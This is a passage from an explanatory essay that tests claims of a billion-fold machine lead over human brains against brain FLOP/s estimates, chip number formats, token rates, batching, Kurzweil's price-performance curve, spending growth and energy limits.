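| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | The data centre's lead over one brain | FLOP/s for a billion-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^13 | 10 million | 10^22 |
| Middle | 10^15 | 100,000 | 10^24 |
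| High | 10^17 | 1,000 | 10^26 |
| Very high, less than 10% likely to be too low | 10^21 | a tenth of a brain | 10^30 |

A writer could truthfully report that this data centre has the computing power of ten million brains or of a thousand, depending on the estimate used for the brain. On the very high estimate, it has less than one brain's. The usual mistake is to print one of these ratios without the range, as if the brain's FLOP/s had been measured, like its weight. You can spot it when a writer gives the machine's FLOP/s and the ratio but not the figure assumed for the brain. Dividing the machine's FLOP/s by the ratio recovers that figure. If it is 10^13, the writer has used the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and the machine's lead could easily be 10,000 times smaller.

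It is more honest to write "about 100,000 brains, and plausibly from 1,000 to ten million". The same spread applies to claims about humanity as a whole. Matching everyone alive would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, with a range from 8 × 10^22 on the low estimate to 8 × 10^26 on the high one.

Uncertainty about how much the brain computes affects projected dates less than projected ratios. The low and high estimates differ by four orders of magnitude, or about 13 doublings. If machines double in speed every year, a billion-fold lead that arrives in 2049 on the middle estimate would arrive in about 2042 on the low one and 2056 on the high one. With a doubling every 18 months, the range widens to 2039 to 2059. Neuroscientists haven't settled on an estimate, so a projection that gives a single year leaves out this uncertainty.

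## Measuring how fast machines are now

Chip makers publish specifications, but these can list several speeds for the same chip. Nvidia lists seven for Rubin, the AI chip it began producing in volume in 2026, and the fastest is about 1,500 times the slowest. The speeds differ mainly in number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Engineers who simulate weather or aircraft want 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Language models work well with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, and a chip can process far more of these per second.

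| Number format | FLOP/s of one Rubin chip | Brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, counting skipped zeros | 5 × 10^16 | 50 |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 35 |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 17.5 |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 4 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 0.13 |
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | 0.03 |

The top row counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. A writer could truthfully say the same chip is equivalent to 50 brains or to a thirtieth of one. The 10^15 FLOP/s usually quoted for an H100 is a 16-bit figure, so a fair comparison uses Rubin's 16-bit figure too, which makes Rubin as fast as four H100s.

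### From one chip to the world's total

Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre includes 40,000 Rubin chips. Together they deliver 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 160,000 brain-equivalents. The largest AI sites draw around a gigawatt, ten times as much power, so one filled with Rubin chips would deliver 1.6 million brain-equivalents.

Most existing sites hold older chips, but the world total suggests a similar figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. In January 2026 it estimated that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents and drew over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

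At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 15 million H100-equivalents equal 15 million brain-equivalents. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a higher total of 21.3 million for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the stock tripled during that year. If it tripled again in 2026, it now stands at roughly 45 to 65 million. The true total may be higher, since Epoch AI cautions in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that its data on chip owners, which cover five chip makers, are incomplete.

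Using the middle estimate for the brain, all the world's AI chips together would need 15 to 22 times as much computing power to match a billion brains, and they have less than 1% of the computing power of all eight billion people. Using the low estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s, the chips passed a billion brains before the end of 2025. Using the high estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, they match about half a million brains.

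### Peak speed and useful work

These are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only when every calculating unit is busy at every step. A supercomputer's actual speed can fall well below its peak. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a task that suits them well. In June 2026 a new machine in Shenzhen, LineShine, took first place with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 80% of its peak (TOP500, 2026).

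A second test, HPCG, makes the machine spend much of its time fetching numbers from memory. LineShine ranks first on this test too, but TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists it at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, under 1% of its peak. LineShine's speed is about 2,700 brain-equivalents by its specification, 2,200 on the first test and 22 on the second. It is about five times as fast as Fugaku on the first test, but less than 1.4 times as fast on the second.

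Mixing number formats makes such comparisons even less reliable. At 64 bits, the 40,000-chip data centre has a peak of 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about half of LineShine's. Nvidia's headline figure for the data centre is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which makes it seem 900 times faster than LineShine, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers with skipped zeros.

AI work usually runs closer to the first test than to the second when the machine has many users. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, assumed that an H100 can sustain at most 70% of its rated arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a theoretical model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model with a trillion weights. In the best fit, the chips did arithmetic at 65% of their peak speed but moved data at only 30% of their peak rate. Before the fitting, the theoretical model had overestimated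 the test speeds fivefold on average.

### Tokens per second

FLOP/s are a poor guide to how long a user will wait for an answer. The company Artificial Analysis measures the speed customers get. For two leading models of September 2026, it measured 62.2 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*) and 54 for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis). *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* lists 78.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. These rates are close to the 50 tokens a second that Erdil calculated for a typical large model in early 2024. Standard writing speed has improved far less since then than the models themselves.

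Customers can pay for more speed. Claude Opus 5 normally writes 52.8 tokens a second, and its fast mode is about 2.5 times as fast, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Such modes can slow down over time. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* found that the fast mode of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had dropped from over 100 tokens a second to about 70. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol. The service runs on Cerebras chips, each made from an entire silicon wafer.

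Cerebras had already reached 981 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, another trillion-weight model. That was nearly seven times the speed of ordinary cloud services (VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model*). Smaller models run faster. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reported that the newest Cerebras system wrote more than 4,400 tokens a second with a model of about 120 billion weights. Taalas, a chip company, claims 17,000 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion weights.

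Comparing these rates with human speeds requires converting words to tokens. *Why we need more compute for inference* uses 0.75 words per token. At that ratio, reading 250 words a minute is about 6 tokens a second, and ordinary speech, at around 150 words a minute, is about 3 tokens a second. The advanced typist in Zheng and Meister's calculation, at 120 words a minute, produces 2.7 tokens a second.

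| Tokens a second | Example | Times faster than speech | Times faster than reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A leading model at standard speed | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | A faster paid service | about 30 | 17 |
| 750 | GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | 250 | 125 |
| 3,000 | Between the two examples on either side | 1,000 | 500 |
| 17,000 | An 8-billion-weight model on Taalas's chip | 5,700 | 2,800 |
| 3 billion | Nothing yet | 1 billion | 500 million |

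Even the Taalas chip would have to be about 180,000 times faster to match the last row, and it runs a small model much weaker than the leading ones. The size of the model is the first thing to check when a report gives a very high token rate.

### Why adding chips doesn't speed up one answer

A company with 40,000 chips can't put them all to work on one answer and finish it 40,000 times sooner. Erdil's calculations show why:

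1. The model writes tokens in order, so extra chips can help only with the work inside each token.
2. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 billion bytes. An H100 reads at most 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so one chip would need 42 milliseconds per token even if the arithmetic took no time and its memory were large enough to hold the model.
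3. Several chips can divide the weights and read their shares at the same time. But each chip then has only part of the result, and the chips must exchange their parts and add them up before the next step can begin. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four such exchanges in each, which makes 320 waits per token.
4. The more chips take part in an exchange, the longer it takes.

In Erdil's simplest version, the milliseconds per token on N chips are 42/N for reading plus 0.64 × (√N − 1) for waiting. The reading time shrinks as chips are added and the waiting time grows, so beyond some number of chips the answer gets slower:

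| H100s | Reading (milliseconds) | Waiting (milliseconds) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | about 90 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | about 220 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | about 160 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.2 | about 80 |

The formula is crude, and with hundreds of chips engineers would choose connections that shorten the waits. Erdil's fuller calculation still finds a number of chips at which each model runs fastest. Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model in the same family, reaches its top speed of 122 tokens a second on 48 H100s. At two operations per weight for each token, that speed takes about 10^14 FLOP/s. The chips therefore do about a tenth of one brain-equivalent of useful work, although they are rated at 48 brain-equivalents.

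Newer chips have raised speeds less than their specifications suggest. The H100 does about ten times as much arithmetic per second as the V100, but Erdil's top speed for Llama 3 70B rises only from 105 tokens a second on V100s to 152 on H100s. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* gives a rule of thumb that the token rate rises with the cube root of memory speed and falls with the square root of model size. Memory eight times as fast would double the rate, while a model with 100 times as many weights would generate tokens a tenth as fast.

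Reading a prompt avoids the first obstacle, because the model has all the prompt's tokens from the start and can process them in parallel. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips could do the arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt in a millisecond. A person would need 24 minutes to read it, about 1.4 million times as long. Real systems take many times longer than a millisecond, but machines still lead people by far more in reading than in writing.

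Engineers have found ways to reduce the other delays. One is speculative decoding, in which a small, quick model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of passing, a draft of four yields about three tokens for one reading of the large model's weights. The large model replaces the first token it rejects, so quality doesn't suffer. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that this could double the speed. By 2026 the best versions tripled output when reading from memory was the limit.

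Another way is to put the weights closer to the arithmetic. Cerebras keeps them on the wafer, next to its 900,000 calculating cores, which can read them at a combined 21 quadrillion bytes a second, about 6,400 times the H100's memory speed. A large model still needs several wafers, but each wafer holds whole layers and has to pass only its finished result to the next (Cerebras, 2026). Taalas goes further and builds the weights of one model into the chip. Its product resembles, on a small scale, the machine sketched by the engineer who commented on Erdil's earlier post, who didn't expect anyone to build it.

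Special chips may not be necessary. In June 2026 the phone maker Xiaomi and its partner TileRT passed 1,000 tokens a second with a trillion-weight model on an ordinary server with eight AI chips (Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026)). Erdil's top speeds of 100 to 200 tokens a second were therefore limits of the H100 and its standard software in 2025. The steps must still run in order, though, and nobody has got from 1,000 to a million tokens a second by buying more servers.

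### Speed for one user or output for everyone

Hardware can write 1,000 tokens a second, but most customers get about 60 because of batching, in which a machine works on many people's answers at once. The chips have to read the model's weights to write even one token, and they can use each reading for a hundred answers almost as easily as for one.

Epoch AI worked through the case of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, from the Nvidia generation before Rubin. Its trillion weights take up 500 billion bytes, and the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read them at peak speed. For 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, Epoch AI's formulas give these speeds on paper:

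| Users at once | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 670,000 |
| 2,000 | 330 | 670,000 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 670,000 |

Going from 100 users to 870 multiplies total output by six and reduces each user's speed by less than a third. Beyond 870, the arithmetic units are fully occupied, so adding users slows everyone down without raising the total. Real systems reach this trade-off at lower speeds. Epoch AI's fit to the test runs includes a delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, which alone would limit each user to about 200 tokens a second without speculative decoding.

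The trade-off is steepest near a machine's top speed. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3.1 405B, 48 H100s working on one answer generate 122 tokens a second, or 2.5 per chip. An economical setup uses eight chips to generate 58 answers at once, each at 61 tokens a second, for a total of about 440 tokens a second per chip. Halving the speed of each answer thus yields more than 170 times as much text from each chip.

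### How many copies could run at once

Throughput can also be used to run more copies of a model. Epoch AI estimated how much text the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate was 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Output falls as prompts get longer because the chips have to handle more data for each new token.

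Epoch AI took 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users find acceptable. Dividing the totals by that speed gives 570 million, 170 million or 14 million copies running at once. AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming, need the longer prompts, so 14 to 170 million is the better range for "AI workers". Epoch AI finds that capacity more than triples each year, which makes the range for late 2026 roughly 50 to 600 million. However, the leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same chips would run fewer copies of them.

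By this estimate, one narrow version of the billion-fold claim has already come true. A person speaks about 3 tokens a second, so 6 billion tokens a second equals two billion people talking without a pause. By the end of 2025, the world's machines could together produce text at that rate, at least with short and medium prompts, though no single conversation became a billion times faster.

A common way to inflate these numbers is to multiply the largest number of copies by the fastest token rate. If 570 million copies each wrote 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce 570 billion tokens a second, 28 times the total implied by Epoch AI's estimate. That total already includes each copy's speed, and running each copy faster means the chips can run fewer of them.

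Some token counts include the text models take in as well as the text they produce. Google said publicly that it served 1.2 billion tokens a second, a figure that very likely includes users' prompts. Epoch AI estimated the output at about 130 million tokens a second, assuming eight tokens of prompt for each token of answer.

A brain-equivalent is also different from an AI worker. The chips in Epoch AI's calculation amount to 6 to 9 million brain-equivalents, each of which could run between two and nearly a hundred copies of an AI model. If the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is right, a copy of Kimi K2.6 uses far less computing than a person does, though it doesn't do the same work.

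### Tokens are not thoughts

People don't say everything they think, so a model that writes 20 times faster than people talk does not necessarily think 20 times faster. A person may see at a glance that a glass is about to fall off a table, while a model may write several sentences to reach the same conclusion. Models also do some reasoning within the calculation that produces each token, without writing it down, and a token count doesn't include that work.

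Models also differ in how many tokens they use on the same tasks. On Artificial Analysis's set of tests, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 110 million tokens and GPT-6 Astra wrote 60 million. Fable wrote tokens about 15% faster, but at those rates it would take about 60% longer than Astra to write its answers.

Time per task is a better measure of how long a user waits. In November 2026, the top-scoring entry on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* took 198 seconds to begin its answer and 41.5 minutes to complete an average task. Generating tokens faster shortens the wait, but not in proportion. Cerebras reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, generating tokens at up to 14 times its standard rate, finished professional tasks 5.6 times faster and difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. An agent also spends time running programs and waiting for other computers to respond, which a faster model doesn't speed up.

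## Projecting the hardware forward

Kurzweil's projection for 2045 is easier to check than most billion-fold claims because he published the arithmetic behind it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs it from the book. The main steps are:

1. One brain performs 10^16 calculations a second. Kurzweil rounds the population up to ten billion, so all human brains together perform 10^26.
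2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second. By the mid-2040s it buys 10^26, as much as all of humanity.
3. By 2030 the world spends $10^12, or a trillion dollars, on computing each year.
4. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000. The computers built in a single year of the mid-2040s therefore add 10^35 calculations a second, a billion times humanity's total.

In step 2, $1,000 buys exactly one humanity's worth of computing, so the billion is just a trillion dollars divided by $1,000. If the world spent five trillion dollars, the answer would be five billion.

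The result is a total capacity and doesn't measure how fast any one machine thinks. Machines that think no faster than people would match the projection if each $1,000 worth could run ten billion minds at once.

Almost all the growth is in step 2. Getting from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 14 years takes thirty doublings, or one every five to six months. AI Impacts also gives an upper figure for the early 2030s that is a thousand times higher, but even starting from there, computing per dollar would have to double about every eight months.

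AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil compares the computers built in one year, a flow, with all the brains that exist, a stock. On his website, he also refers to the intelligence "created in that year". The distinction makes little difference in practice, because if production grows 2.5-fold a year and no computer ever wears out, the whole stock is only 1.67 times the latest year's production. Epoch AI similarly notes that two years of shipments would account for most of today's stock of AI chips even if chips lasted forever.

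The choice of threshold is harder to defend. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing capacity built each year in the early 2030s will equal that of all human brains combined. He says this won't be the singularity, his term for a profound and disruptive change in human capability, because intelligence won't have expanded enough. AI Impacts sees no reason why the change should require a billionfold increase, though that number might serve as an upper bound.

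Kurzweil himself calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient", since the machines also need the right software. He expected that software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and argued that brain scans and models were improving exponentially. AI Impacts replies that he never expressed this progress in years or compared it with the hardware's, so he hasn't shown that the two would arrive together. Later language models came mostly from training neural networks on text, which didn't require a map of the brain.

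### Checking the curve against what happened

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), includes a formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.5, and six times 4.5 minus 11 is 16. So $1,000 should have bought 10^16 calculations a second that year, or one brain. The formula doesn't reach 10^26 until 2049. In 2045 it gives 2.4 × 10^24, which would make a trillion dollars' worth of computers 24 million times as powerful as humanity, well short of a billion. (Gawdat's date is also 2049, which may be a coincidence.)

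The formula grows faster than an ordinary exponential because its doubling time shrinks, from 14 months in 2005 to 8 in 2049. Kurzweil derives this from a simple model. Better computers help engineers learn how to build the next ones, so knowledge, W, grows in proportion to itself (dW/dt = kW), which gives a constant doubling time. He then multiplies by the resources devoted to computing, N, to get dW/dt = kNW. If N also grows exponentially, the doubling time shrinks. The acceleration in his model therefore depends on growing budgets, since a constant N would make the doubling time constant again.

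Eighteen years after the first book came out, there was enough data to test its curve. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar by then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings, or one every 16 months, which matches the rate he gives. The 2005 formula implied a 220,000-fold increase over the same period, 20 times the reported increase.

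Kurzweil's price-performance value for 2023 is about 130 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. The table extends it at one doubling every 16 months:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000, by the 2005 formula | From Kurzweil's later figures | Formula too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 4 times |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 80 times |
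| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 200,000 times |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^20 | 1.5 million times |

Computing per dollar would double 16.5 times from 2023 to 2045, a gain of about 90,000-fold. In 2045, $1,000 would buy 1.2 × 10^19 calculations a second, about one eight-millionth of the 10^26 in step 2. At the same pace, $1,000 would buy 10^26 in about 2076. A trillion dollars spent in 2045 would buy 120 times humanity's capacity, based on Kurzweil's estimate for the brain.

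Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", which is only a moderate exaggeration for the earlier milestones. His $1,000 brain, due in 2023, arrives in about 2031 on the 16-month trend. The gap is much larger for later milestones because the 2005 curve keeps steepening. He assumed the same steepening in 2009, in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, where he expected information technology to become a million times more powerful in 20 years and a billion times in 25. The last thousandfold increase would therefore take five years, which requires a doubling every six months. Doubling every 16 months gives a 440,000-fold increase over the full 25 years.

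A billion-fold gain in price-performance is possible, since it has already happened once. According to Kurzweil's 2024 book, computing per dollar improved about 2.8 billion-fold in the 47 years from 1969 to 2016.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticizes Kurzweil for cherry-picking his exponential charts. One chart showed the growth in microprocessor clock speed, which was ending as the book went to press.

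For decades, smaller transistors were also faster. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why shrinking them didn't make chips overheat. A transistor's power is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. If engineers shrink every length by 30% and cut the voltage by 30%, C is 0.7 times as large, V² is about half, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor therefore uses about half the power. It also takes up half the area, so the heat from each square centimetre stays the same, a pattern called Dennard scaling.

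Dennard scaling, in which engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors so that heat per unit area stayed constant, ended in the mid-2000s because they could no longer keep cutting the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and at room temperature each 60-millivolt reduction in the voltage at which it switches on can increase the leak as much as tenfold. If engineers shrink the lengths by 30% and raise the clock rate by 40% without lowering the voltage, each transistor uses the same power in half the area. The heat per square centimetre then doubles with every generation and is 32 times as high after five.

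Chip makers gave up on rapid increases in clock speed. Intel's 486 processor started at 25 MHz in 1989, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, a 150-fold rise in 15 years. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version that year. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 GHz.

A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 2004 would have expected chips to reach 200 GHz, a billion times Bostrom's top speed for a neuron, by about 2016. At the pace since 2004, reaching that speed would take about another 140 years. Kurzweil compares the brain's several hundred cycles a second with several billion for digital technology, a gap that has barely grown in two decades.

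Engineers still make transistors smaller, but they use the extra ones to do more calculations in parallel. Nvidia's P100 chip, from 2016, ran at just under 1.5 GHz, and the company's AI chips now run at around 2 GHz. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, which Nvidia began selling in 2025, has about 200 times the P100's performance. Nearly all of that gain is in throughput, so a 16-month doubling doesn't apply to the speed of a single line of thought.

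### What drives the growth, and how long each part can last

Higher transistor density, the subject of Moore's law, is the oldest driver. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that manufacturers now work at close to the scale of single atoms. Transistors can still shrink somewhat, and physical ceilings come later, but density alone is unlikely to provide 30 more doublings.

Engineers have nearly used up the gains from lower precision. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput. AI chips have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and the three halvings from 32 to 4 raise throughput about eightfold. Two more halvings would reach a single bit, the minimum, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for even those.

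Specialised design has also helped. Compared with general-purpose chips, AI chips devote more of their area to circuits that do little except multiply grids of numbers. Switching to this design brings a large gain, but engineers can make the switch only once, so later gains have to come from improving the design.

Measurements that hold the number format fixed show slower progress. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that the speed of AI chips at 16 bits rose 36% a year, doubling every 28 months. Epoch AI more recently put growth in performance per chip since 2015 at 1.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Epoch AI's faster rate probably includes some of the gain from smaller number formats.

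Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a task needs but leave the hardware's FLOP/s unchanged. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of model performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much agent work. These gains matter a great deal for what AI can do, but they don't belong in a comparison of operations per second. A writer who multiplies them into a hardware figure should say so and call the result something like ability per dollar.

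The remaining driver is money. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, although he wrote in his appendix that it was already spending about that much. He was too cautious on this point. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's forecast that nine cloud companies alone will spend $957 billion on capital investments in 2026, about double the year before, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

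Part of the increase comes from higher component costs, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), so some of that money buys no extra computing.

The companies may also struggle to keep raising investment this quickly. Epoch AI compared investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash their businesses bring in. Investment was growing about 70% a year and cash 23%, so if those trends continue, combined investment will exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle has already reached that point, while Microsoft doesn't reach it until 2028 on its own trend. After that, the companies have to borrow, issue shares or spend their savings to keep raising investment. They remain profitable and won't necessarily stop, but the need for other funding makes 70% a year a poor guide to the next two decades.

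### The current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023 (likely range 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years. Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months is shorter than either, partly because he follows the best machine available each year, while Epoch AI averages over all the AI chips sold.

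Even the recent rate depends on the dates chosen. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Someone who measured only the second period would report annual doubling, as Gawdat does. The seller's profit also affects the figure. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia lowered its prices, price-performance would rise with no change in the technology.

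Total computing grows faster than any of these. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. It rose about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though these may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures. The record for the largest data centre has grown faster still, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

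### Years to a billion, and the spending mistake

The table shows how long a billion-fold gain takes at different growth rates, starting from the end of 2026. The gain is relative to today's machines, whether they are faster or slower than people.

| Doubling time | Years to a billion-fold gain | Year reached | What has grown at about this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 | 2041 | Computing used to train leading language models (slightly faster, at 5.2 months) |
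| 9 months | 22 | 2049 | Total power of the AI chips sold each quarter |
| 12 months | 30 | 2056 | Computing power, according to Kurzweil in 2005 and Gawdat later |
| 16 months | 40 | 2066 | Price-performance of the best machines, 2005 to 2023 |
| 20 months | 50 | 2076 | Average price-performance of AI chips since 2023 |
| 28 months | 70 | 2096 | Speed of one AI chip at 16 bits |

The nine-month row reaches a billion in 2049, which matches Gawdat's forecast. Treating that match as confirmation makes the most common error in these projections, extending a spending boom as if it were a hardware trend.

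Epoch AI's sales data show how much of the growth in computing came from higher spending and how much from better performance per dollar. Customers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, five times as much. Each dollar bought about 2.35 times as much performance in 2025 as in 2023. Together, these increases meant that customers bought nearly 12 times as much computing in 2025, with the larger part of the growth coming from higher spending.

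Other fast-growing totals split in the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. Dividing growth in computing by growth in cost leaves the part that a fixed budget would still get:

| What is growing | Computing, per year | Spending, per year | Computing per dollar, per year | Years to a billion-fold at the full rate | Years on a fixed budget |
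|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.49 times | 23 | 52 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.3 times | 22 | 73 |
| Training of leading language models | 5 times | 3.5 times | 1.4 times | 13 | 58 |

The quickest test for this error is to convert the projection into money. If sales of AI computing grew a billion-fold by 2049, improvements in price-performance at the recent rate would account for a factor of about 7,600, and spending would have to grow by the remaining factor of 130,000. Spending would then rise from $196 billion a year to more than $25,000 trillion, over 200 times what the world now produces in a year. Shorter projections can fail this test too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year, to an annualized rate of nearly $40 billion. Four more years at that pace would take it to $10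 trillion a year, about a third of the US economy.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, about 125 times the nine cloud companies' investment in 2026. Even if the world spent all its output on computers, larger budgets could supply only seven of the thirty doublings. At 70% growth a year, investment would reach that limit in less than ten years.

Budgets can still make a big difference to nearer dates. On the middle estimate for the brain, the combined computing power of the world's AI chips has to grow 15 to 22 times to match a billion brains. That happens in about 2030 if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, or in about 2033 if spending levels off now and only price-performance improves. Reaching a billion times the computing of all eight billion people takes 37 doublings from today's stock. At 1.7 years per doubling, that takes until about 2090, and a tenfold larger budget would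 bring the date forward by less than six years.

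## Checking the energy and the physical limits

A projection can assume a plausible growth rate and budget and still require more electricity than anyone could supply. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a machine's operations per second by its power in watts gives its operations per joule. Dividing a projected computing capacity, in operations per second, by that figure gives the watts it would need.

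The billion-fold claim faces an energy problem if it means a billion times humanity's computing. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use 160 gigawatts. Even a machine as efficient as a brain would need a billion times that, or 1.6 × 10^20 watts, which is about 900 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. This result doesn't depend on how many FLOP/s a brain performs. A billion times one brain's computing would take only 20 gigawatts at the same efficiency, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors.

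### Operations per joule

The middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s implies that a brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. An H100 runs at the same speed on 700 watts, which is 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. The 100-megawatt data centre that Nvidia plans around its Rubin chips would reach 1.6 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16-bit precision and 1.4 × 10^13 at 4-bit, counting the power for the whole site.

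| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain's operations per joule | Compared with the Rubin site at 16 bits | Compared with the Rubin site at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | machine ahead, 3 times | machine ahead, 28 times |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | brain ahead, 31 times | brain ahead, 4 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | brain ahead, 3,100 times | brain ahead, 360 times |

The brain is probably still more energy-efficient than computers, but estimates of its computing power vary too widely to be sure. Articles that call it thousands of times more efficient usually use a high estimate for the brain, or compare its 20 watts with the power of a whole data centre without accounting for how much computing each does.

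The 4-bit column is a fairer comparison than it looks, because the strength of a synapse carries about 4.7 bits of information, according to an estimate used in *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025). Olin-Ammentorp also compares efficiency without converting the brain's work to FLOP/s. At 0.7 spikes a second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, a brain handles 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey he used fell below that range, though some 4-bit and 8-bit designs approached or passed its lower end. The Rubin site's 14 trillion would fall within it. The comparison treats one synaptic event as one multiplication, which Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges is a simplification.

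### Energy per finished task

Comparing the energy used to finish a piece of work avoids the brain estimate. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, gave AI models 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations and measured the energy their processors and memory used. Another model judged each result against a human expert's unaided work, without being told which was which.

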